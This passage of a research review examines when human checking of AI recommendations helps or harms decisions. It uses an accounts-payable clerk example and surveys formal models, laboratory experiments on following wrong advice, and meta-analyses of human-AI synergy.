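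Deference hurts the firm when the clerk has less at stake than the firm does. Suppose a clerk who checks fully is right 85% of the time, a full check takes $1.50 of the clerk's time, and an average error costs the firm $100. The firm should then want the clerk to accept recommendations without checking from any AI that is at least 83.5% accurate, since checking would improve accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But if the clerk minds an error only as much as losing $5, and minds the work of checking as much as losing $1.50, the clerk will accept recommendations from any AI above 55%. The firm loses money when the clerk defers to an AI with accuracy between 55% and 83.5%. A clerk who expects to be fired for one mistake, however, will check far more than the firm would want.

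*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this difference into a fuller model. The firm has its own reward and loss for each decision, and it weights the worker's effort by ξ, which is 1 if the firm bears the full cost. Workers can also let the AI do the task and choose how thoroughly to check its output. Giving workers AI can make the firm worse off, but not when the firm and the worker have the same stakes and ξ is 1.

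In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI is 65% accurate, the worker is 75% accurate, and the firm has nearly twice as much at stake as the worker. A worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task and is bad at checking will accept everything the AI recommends, because checking isn't worth the effort. The worker's payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.1, while the firm's falls from 6.9 to 4.9. A colleague who is equally good at the task but much better at checking will find about 59% of the AI's errors, and the firm's payoff rises to 8.6. Huang and colleagues prove that a tiny difference in checking skill can produce such a jump in behaviour. A firm that hires reviewers for how well they do the original task may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill.

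Their model overstates the benefit of checking, however, because it assumes that a worker redoes a task only after finding a real error, which makes the false-override rate zero. But the people who judged used-car prices changed more than a quarter of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

### Checking a little instead of everything

The drop from 85% to 76% depends on the assumption that a person either solves the problem fully or not at all. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) let the person choose how much to investigate after seeing the advice. They prove that when there are only two possible truths, such as "owed" and "not owed", advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, under a broad class of costs for gathering information.

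Without the AI, a clerk might check documents until 90% sure of one answer or the other. The AI's advice changes how sure the clerk is at the start, but not how sure they must be to stop. If the advice alone makes the clerk more than 90% sure, they stop immediately. Otherwise, they check documents until they are 90% sure, as before. The clerk therefore does less work without making worse decisions. The proof assumes that the clerk knows exactly how reliable the advice is, but real clerks often don't.

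The guarantee fails when there are three possible truths. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that slightly helps low-risk patients, greatly helps severe cases and harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop testing, even when the tests they would have run without it would have led to better treatment. Making the advice more informative doesn't always fix this, because decisions can get worse before they get better.

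A firm can still learn from the two-truth case. The effort model's worst result depends on the clerk having no option between accepting the recommendation and redoing the whole case. A clerk who can open one delivery note in ten seconds does have such an option.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) leaves effort out of its model and assumes that the worker considers all the evidence but may combine it incorrectly.

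Suppose a missing delivery note is four times as common among fake invoices as among genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4. A clerk who started at even odds and finds the note missing should put the odds of a fake at 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, unrelated warning sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sign adds about 1.39 to a running total, and a total above zero means the invoice is more likely fake than genuine.

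Now suppose the second warning comes from the software, which issued it because of the same missing note. The clerk has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%, but a clerk who treats the warning as fresh evidence goes to 94%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

In the model, each side's total evidence, whether the person's or the AI's, is a normally distributed log-likelihood ratio. Its mean is τ in the direction of the truth and its variance is 2τ, where τ measures that side's capability. A side working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A person with τ_H = 2 is right 84.1% of the time, and an AI with τ_A = 1 is right 76.0% of the time.

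Call the overlap s. It is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Call the person's trust w, so that w = 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value and w = 0.5 means giving it half weight. A person who ignores the overlap adds their own evidence to w times the AI's, and the team's accuracy is:

Φ( (τ_H + w × τ_A) / √(2 × [τ_H + w × (w + 2s) × τ_A]) )

The term with 2s is the penalty for double-counting. With full trust, the team is 87.5% accurate when the overlap is 0.2 and 83.9% accurate when it is 0.8. At an overlap of 0.8, the person would do slightly better without the AI.

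A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would get 87.5% and 84.5%. Such a person never does worse than either side alone, so in this model any harm comes from how people combine the evidence.

The harm is small, though. If this person fully trusts the AI, the worst case is an AI that is about 72% accurate and has no evidence of its own, which lowers the person's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. In the effort example, deferring could lower accuracy by up to 10 points. Double-counting alone is unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy, unless people give the AI's evidence far more weight than the AI's accuracy implies.

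### Who is most accurate

Kong and colleagues work out when the person alone, the team or the AI alone is most accurate, assuming the person ignores the overlap completely. The person alone is best when:

τ_A < τ_H × (w + 2s − 2)/w

The right-hand side is positive only if s is above 1 − w/2, so with full trust the overlap must exceed one half. The AI alone is best when:

τ_A > τ_H × [2w − 1 + √((2w − 1)² + 8ws)]/(4ws)

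Between the two limits, the team is best. For the 84.1% accurate person with full trust, the formulas give these ranges for the AI's accuracy:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Below 96.5% | Above 96.5% |
| 0.8 | Below 78.1% | 78.1% to 86.0% | Above 86.0% |

Synergy, where the pair does better than either member alone, is easier to achieve when the two rely on less of the same information. If software reads the same purchase order as the clerk, it has to be almost exactly as good as the clerk to produce synergy. If it instead compares the bank account with four thousand earlier bills, it can be much worse or much better than the clerk, and the pair will still outperform both.

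Buying a more capable AI won't necessarily reduce the overlap. If a clerk has 60 of the 100 relevant clues and an AI has a random selection of the same 100, the clerk will already have 60% of the AI's clues on average, however many the AI has. Reducing the overlap requires an AI that looks for clues the clerk is likely to miss.

Trusting the AI too little can partly cancel the double-counting. If the person gives the AI's evidence half weight, accuracy at overlap 0.8 rises from 83.9% to 84.4%, almost the best possible. At overlap 0.2, it falls from 87.5% to 87.1%. So training clerks to trust the software fully might improve accuracy with one product and reduce it with another.

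### What the ChatBench workers did

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each had help from one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 of these workers, who answered alone before seeing a definite recommendation. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

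That is a large augmentation effect, but there was no clear synergy. Workers with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, and GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. Workers with Llama got 79.5% right, and Llama alone got 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the published counts, workers corrected about 38% of GPT-4o's wrong answers (c) and changed about 9% of its right answers to wrong ones (d), a ratio of 4.4. Workers using Llama behaved almost identically, with rates of 33% and 8% and a ratio of 4.2. But the ratio needed to beat the AI alone was 3.7 for Llama and 7.6 for GPT-4o, so human review slightly raised accuracy with Llama, the weaker model, and lowered it with GPT-4o.

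The model estimates trust at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Taken literally, this means workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The effort model predicts the opposite, that people will defer, but these workers answered the question before they saw the AI's recommendation, so deferring saved them little work.

The estimate also exaggerates how unreasonable the workers were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw a single conversation and couldn't know that figure, so some of their apparent distrust probably came from missing information.

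In a simulation that supports this reading, Kong and colleagues took the cases where a worker and the AI disagreed and replaced the worker's choice with that of a rule based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the weaker model, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule ignored, and this may have helped them spot Llama's mistakes.

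Overlap was low, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and highest in maths. These figures are uncertain, since a second method gave 0.48 and 0.37, reversing the order of the two models. Even the higher figures are too low for double-counting to make the team worse than the person alone, which at a trust of 0.285 requires an overlap above 0.86. An accounts office where the clerk and the software read the same three documents might well reach that level, but nobody has measured it.

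### No fixed rule is always safe

A firm might hope to avoid these problems by using a fixed rule, instead of the clerk's judgment, to combine the two opinions. The clerk and the software would each give a probability that the invoice is genuine, and the rule would turn the two numbers into a decision, for example by averaging them or following whichever side is more confident.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for combining a clerk's judgments with an AI's will, in some situations, make more errors than either of them, unless it essentially always follows the same one. They assume that both are calibrated, which means that among the invoices to which each gives a 60% chance of being genuine, 60% are genuine. Almost no clerk is that good at judging their own uncertainty, so the assumption favours collaboration.

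A batch of 17 invoices shows how this can happen:

| Number of invoices | Clerk's probability of genuine | Software's probability of genuine | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Genuine |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Fake |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | Fake |

The clerk and the software are both calibrated. Three of the five invoices that the clerk rates 60% likely to be genuine are genuine, as are three of the fifteen that the software rates 20% likely. The clerk alone would pay all five and make two errors, while the software alone would reject everything and make three. On the genuine invoices, the software's 20% is further from 50% than the clerk's 60%, so a rule that follows the more confident side rejects them and also makes three errors. Averaging the two estimates gives 40%, which leads to the same three errors.

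So far, the rule has only matched the error count of whichever did worse, the clerk or the software. If the two swap roles in a second batch of 17, they each make five errors over the 34 invoices, and the rule makes six.

The general proof follows the same steps. If a rule doesn't always follow the clerk, it must go against the clerk at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a batch in which the rule's decision is wrong for every invoice with that pair. They then add invoices that one side or the other identifies with certainty, until both sides are calibrated. In this batch the rule does worse than the clerk and no better than the software. They build another batch around a pair where the rule goes against the software, and mix the two batches. With more than two sides, they build one batch for each.

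The exception is when a calibrated side gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That side is then always right, so a rule can safely follow it. A firm could therefore let the software decide by default and have the clerk override only obvious mistakes, such as a bill the clerk knows the company has already paid. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the correct probability may change once the other side's answer is known. Feeling certain isn't enough either, since ChatBench workers who called themselves "very confident" in their own answers were right 79% of the time.

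The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often combining fails in practice. A rule that does badly on specially built batches may work well on most real ones. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of errors. If a firm instead scores probabilities by their squared error, averaging the two sides' probabilities is never worse than using the less accurate side's alone.

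### What a firm would need to know

The fixed rule fails in the example because it ignores how the two probabilities occur together. The clerk is unsure only because of two fakes that the software can identify, and the software is unsure only because of twelve fakes that the clerk can identify. An invoice that neither identifies as fake must therefore be genuine. Someone with records of past cases would notice that "60% and 20%" had always meant a genuine invoice, and would get all 34 right.

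Peng and colleagues conclude that successful methods rely either on this kind of learned knowledge of how both sides' predictions relate to the outcome or on independence. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A firm can't assume independence between a clerk and software that read the same documents, so it usually needs the records. The ideal worker in Kong and colleagues' model never loses by using the AI because they already know both sides' capabilities and how these overlap.

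Another way to use such knowledge is to build it into the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that a prediction combined from a person's answer and an AI's probabilities can fail to be calibrated to what the person knew. Multicalibration, which trains the AI to be calibrated across both sides' information, can solve this. But the AI's prediction then already contains what the person could add, so combining the two adds little.

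The clerk and the software could also discuss the case. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes agreement protocols, in which a person and a model exchange feedback until they reach the same view. This can bring out evidence that their two probabilities alone don't show, which a fixed rule can't do. The paper's own method instead has the two sides produce a set of possible answers. The set should keep the right answer if the person had it and add it if the person missed it, but someone still has to choose from it.

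For invoices, the records are probably the most practical option. The audits that measure c and d could supply them, if the firm also stored the software's probability and the clerk's own estimate, made before seeing the software's. A few hundred cases might reveal a common pattern, such as clerks being right about new suppliers when the software disagrees. Rare combinations would take much longer to learn, and the firm would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

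## Laboratory experiments on following wrong advice

The models explain why clerks might accept recommendations they could have improved on, but not how often this happens. The frequency is hard to measure in offices because nobody there knows, when a clerk decides, which recommendations are wrong. In the laboratory, researchers choose questions with known answers, make some of the advice wrong and count how many people follow the wrong advice. Another group usually answers the same questions without advice.

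Suppose clerks working alone spot 80 of 100 forged invoices, and similar clerks spot only 50 when software recommends paying all 100. The correction rate c is 0.50, and 30 of the 50 missed forgeries count as over-reliance.

In some experiments, participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. Researchers can then identify individuals who over-rely on advice, since anyone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has followed bad advice. When the answer is a number, psychologists measure "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and changes to 155 has a weight on advice of 25%.

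In other experiments, the advice appears with the question or on request, as it does in most office software. Researchers then can't tell what each participant would have answered alone, so they need a comparison group that gets no advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of experiments on matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that people follow wrong advice less if they decide before seeing it. Experiments in which participants answer first may therefore understate how often a clerk would follow software that shows its advice immediately.

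### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Little online text mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

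In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. A repeat used stored wrong answers to rule out technical failures, and people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments also counted right answers. Some of their participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

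| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no pay for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, pay for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no pay for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, pay for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no pay for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, pay for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

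Unpaid participants in experiment 3 got 28 of every 100 questions right on their own, declined to answer 32 and got 40 wrong. With AI, they got 11 right, declined 2 and got 87 wrong. If they had asked the AI only when they had no idea, they would still have got about 28 right, so ignorance alone can't explain the drop. Across the three experiments, unpaid participants with AI lost about two thirds of the right answers they would have given without it.

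People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without pay was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people working alone. Part of this gap exists because people working alone declined to answer more often and presumably felt unsure when they did. But even if they all reported zero confidence on the questions they declined, their average on the rest would be only about 36.

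Declining to decide matters in a business because it sends the case to someone better placed to decide. A clerk who writes "not sure" on an invoice sends it to a supervisor, while one who accepts a plausible answer pays it. The accuracy formula T includes only right and wrong final decisions, so it doesn't measure the loss of these referrals.

Financial incentives reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In experiment 3, people who stood to gain or lose money asked the AI 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 for those who did not. In experiment 4, which displayed the advice automatically, incentives raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, still about half the share among people without AI. Incentives made no difference to the accuracy of people working alone in either experiment, so the gain probably came from following the advice less. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted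 that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on how often people declined, but they found no evidence of this.

The losses were small, but participants could easily have avoided them by declining every question. In experiment 3, the published rates imply that an average paid participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

### Faces with advice that was right half the time

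*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that was wrong exactly half the time. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, 40 of them photographs of real people and 40 computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction of "real" or "synthetic". Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and the others that they came from people. The researchers had in fact invented the predictions, which no participant knew, and they paid everyone £5 regardless of performance.

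On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. The rate at which they overrode wrong predictions, c, was therefore about 0.57, and the false-override rate, d, was about 0.24. Overall, they classified 66% of the faces correctly, compared with 67% in an earlier study without advice. The source of the advice made no significant difference.

The counts don't support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was right. Someone who is right about 67% of the faces and never looks at the guidance will still agree with about 27 of the 40 right predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones, because right predictions match right answers. The participants agreed with about three and a half more right predictions than that, and four more wrong ones. So the advice seems to have increased agreement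 by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, with the two effects on accuracy cancelling out. This comparison is only approximate because the baseline comes from different people.

Participants' own accounts fit this reading. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with as many right predictions on average as those who said they had ignored it (29.6), but with more wrong ones (20.1 compared with 14.0). However, participants chose how much to use the guidance, and people who are worse at judging faces may rely on advice more.

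### Job applicants and biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human review would remove racial bias from an AI's hiring recommendations. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which four in five organizations that screen applicants with AI said a person reviews each case before a rejection.

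The 528 participants, recruited online, read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to pick three candidates. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and helped disguise the purpose of the study. Participants who left out the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. After a first round without AI, participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were either neutral or biased. The moderately biased recommendations copied the preferences of real language models in a screening test, and the severely biased ones included every candidate from one group and none from the other.

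For high-status jobs, participants without AI favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. The figure was 75%, almost exactly the AI's own rate, when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, and 90% when it was severely biased towards them. When the AI was severely biased towards non-white candidates, the figure was 9%. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted strongly towards them when the AI favoured the non-white candidates.

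Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the university, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But people still followed the AI about nine times in ten when it recommended both white candidates and neither of the others, which is about as obvious as bias in a single recommendation can be.

This experiment can't measure a correction rate, because no choice between equally qualified people is wrong. Using the AI's recommendation to break a tie is reasonable in a single case. The harm appears only when hundreds of recruiters break ties in the same direction, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations. A company that relies on individual reviewers to catch bias expects them to notice a pattern that someone reviewing the whole year's decisions could find much more easily.

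### People who reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people trusted algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast more accurately from the same information. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

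Before the forecasts that counted, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen the model make 10 or 15 practice forecasts, with the right answer shown after each. In all four studies that varied this experience, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw that the model's were more accurate, and in three of the four studies even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen its forecasts. In the first study, choosing the person over the model cost participants an average of 40 cents on a bonus of $1.78.

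Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, people who had seen its forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own larger errors barely changed their confidence in themselves. The task was likely to disappoint them, because nobody can forecast a student's career precisely and the model was off by 23 percentiles on average. Participants also had to use the model for every forecast or not at all, whereas a clerk can reject one recommendation and accept the next.

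Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and it could be expensive for companies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, but this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The man weighed 164. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic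 attraction (38% and 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

These participants still didn't follow the algorithm enough. In a further experiment, they knew that its estimate combined 314 people's guesses, so they should have adopted it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of 34%. The ChatBench workers, who also answered first, gave the AI too little weight as well. Experts underweighted advice even more. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants who had the algorithm's help.

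The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's were not shown any mistakes by the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of the Dietvorst tasks without showing any past performance, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own estimate, and 88% chose it over another participant's estimate. People seem to rate algorithms above other people and slightly above themselves, but rate an algorithm lower once they have seen it make mistakes.

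### What people learn from feedback

If trust depends on seeing mistakes, it should also depend on whether anyone points them out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this using conversations with an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth was used to measure how much participants had come to trust the assistant.

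When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant's record mattered. Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning and relied on it less only when they saw it fail.

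Feedback doesn't protect people from wrong advice when the assistant is usually right. In the first experiment, some participants saw the assistant give four right answers and then argue for a wrong one. The wrong advice moved their confidence 46 points towards the wrong answer, about as far as right advice moved other participants. Only 24 people were in this group, but a clerk whose software has a good record is in a similar situation.

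These results suggest that the same clerk could show both problems at different times. Most invoices bring no feedback on whether the decision was right, so the clerk may accept wrong recommendations for months without losing any trust in the software. If an auditor then finds that the software approved a large forgery, the clerk may start overriding correct recommendations. Dietvorst's results suggest that this reaction could be out of proportion to the software's error rate. Jones's results are more reassuring, since an AI assistant gained more from a good record than a human advisor did.

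### From following wrong advice to total risk

An experiment in which all the advice is wrong measures only how often people correct wrong advice. Total errors also depend on how accurate the AI is and how often people override it when it is right. Suppose software is right on 950 of 1,000 invoices. If clerks corrected only 9% of its mistakes, roughly the rate among unpaid participants in the film experiments, and never overrode a right answer, they would make about 46 errors. If they behaved like Pearson's participants, they would correct 57% of the mistakes but override 24% of the right recommendations, for a total of about 250 errors. That is more than five times as many, even though they would do better in an experiment where all the advice was wrong. In practice, they would probably override the software less once they knew it was 95% accurate.

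In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the chatbot raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than 62.5% of its answers are wrong.

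With a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would give a net gain of 23 points. Access would then increase risk only if the errors the chatbot causes cost more than about 32 times as much as the ones it prevents. That can happen in accounts payable, given the 200-fold difference in the earlier invoice example.

This calculation assumes that people treat rare mistakes the same way as common ones, which nobody has shown. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually right. Rarer mistakes may make a clerk less alert, but a clerk also has a job to lose, while most participants had only a few cents or nothing at stake.

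### Tasks that give people no way to check

A fair criticism of these experiments is that some participants had no way to tell right advice from wrong. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, people had to say which of several strangers was a terrorist. Hardly anyone working alone picked the person labelled C, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had identified him. They had no evidence that could have contradicted the AI, so the result shows that they believed it but shows little about whether they would have ignored such evidence. Jones's questions have a milder version of this problem. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, when guessing would have given 50%.

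The objection also explains part of the film results. Someone who can't remember the uniform and thinks the AI is probably right should answer, because a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense given that confidence. Their mistake was to trust the AI that much. But the objection can't explain why people with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, since some of those with AI must have known or been able to guess the same answers as those without it.

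Shaw and Nave's puzzles are less prone to this problem, because people can check an answer by working through it. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants who received a bonus and immediate feedback rejected 42% of faulty answers, while those who received neither rejected 20%. Many of the people who accepted wrong answers could therefore have caught them. The experiment changed pay and feedback together, so it doesn't show which helped.

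A clerk checking an invoice can detect a missing delivery by opening one document, but may have no way to detect a good forgery. A company that plants mistakes to test its clerks should count the two kinds separately, because more careful checking would catch the missing delivery, while catching the forgery requires better information. Trials with pathologists and graders test the first kind, since participants can examine the slide or essay themselves.

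## Pooled experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Most experiments on advice compare people who receive it with people who don't. This comparison can reveal augmentation but not synergy, because it doesn't measure how well the AI does alone. A test for synergy needs three groups, or arms: people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

In one experiment, people read hotel reviews and judged whether each writer had really stayed at the hotel. People working alone got 55% right, people who saw an AI's verdicts got 69%, and the AI alone got 73%. Seeing the verdicts raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but letting people change the AI's answers made the results four points worse than the AI's own. Without the AI-alone result, the experiment would not have shown that loss.

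Researchers who want to pool many such experiments face the problem that some measure accuracy, others minutes, and others a judge's rating of quality. They convert each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores:

g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation × [1 − 3/(4N − 9)]

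N is the total number of people in the two groups, and the bracket corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overstate differences. Suppose 20 clerks with software get 88% of invoices right on average, 20 clerks without it get 85%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then g is about 0.59. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the same 3-point difference would give a g of about 0.29. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but converting g back into a number of errors requires the standard deviation.

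### Results up to 2023

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average there was augmentation, as people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

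Results varied widely around that average. Among 315 comparisons on decision tasks that measured accuracy, people and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%. The synergy score was 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI, and −0.54 where the AI alone did better. The negative score is consistent with the threshold c/d > a/(1−a), which gets harder to meet as the AI becomes more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

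They illustrate this with the hotel reviews and a second task from the same study, in which people identified birds in photographs. The AI again got 73% right, people alone got 81%, and the two together got 90%, which is clear synergy.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, 2023) gives details that complicate the contrast. The AI was a set of prepared answers, right on 22 of the 30 cases each participant saw, but participants were told it was 90% accurate. Each arm had only about 25 people. The team figures of 69% and 90% match an arm in which people also saw a warning on ten cases of a kind the AI often got wrong, such as two similar woodpeckers. To reach 90%, people had to correct at least five of the AI's eight mistakes. On one pair of woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse than people with no AI. The bird result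 is therefore evidence for telling people where an AI fails, as well as for pairing it with people who know the subject.

The hotel participants had the same kind of warning, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy on the flagged reviews. The AI was 40% accurate on short reviews and 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks. Because there were only two possible answers, someone who reversed the AI's verdict on every flagged review and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews.

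A third task, sorting satellite images, shows that people who are better than an AI at a task don't always do better still by working with it. People alone got about 90% right, well above the AI, and adding the AI made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

In the 2024 review, synergy averaged −0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 on creation tasks such as writing. Approving an invoice or a loan would count as a decision task. The average for creation tasks is based on 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two averages was significant. Among types of data, tasks that used only numbers had the lowest average, −1.08, though it is based on just 24 effects. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

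### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. As of October 26, 2026, their analysis covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone (0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (0.18 to 0.52).

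The second number is based on far less data than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, included an arm with the AI alone. The update accepted experiments without that arm, and most did not have one. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. Without eight outliers, the synergy score shrinks to −0.20, which is still negative. That is disappointing because the yearly averages in the earlier review had risen from −0.56 for 2020 to 0.11 for 2023.

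The augmentation figure combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, so a tool that halves the time a clerk needs but prevents no errors can still raise it. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published.

Augmentation and synergy were higher in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Augmentation was also higher where the AI explained its answers, although the 2024 review had found no significant effect of explanations. An explanation could raise augmentation simply by persuading people to follow an AI that is better at the task than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other respects.

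The earlier review had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, and each divided the work differently. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the person's and passed on the rest. The combination got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This arrangement is close to an invoice system that pays routine bills and sends unusual ones to a clerk. In another experiment, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, AI summaries edited by people scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

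### What counts as the AI alone

The performance of AI alone is harder to define with a chatbot, because the quality of an answer depends partly on the question. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found synergy in the ChatBench data, where Kong and colleagues had found no clear synergy. It put GPT-4o alone at 71% and Llama alone at 39%, and people working with either model did better than both that model alone and people alone.

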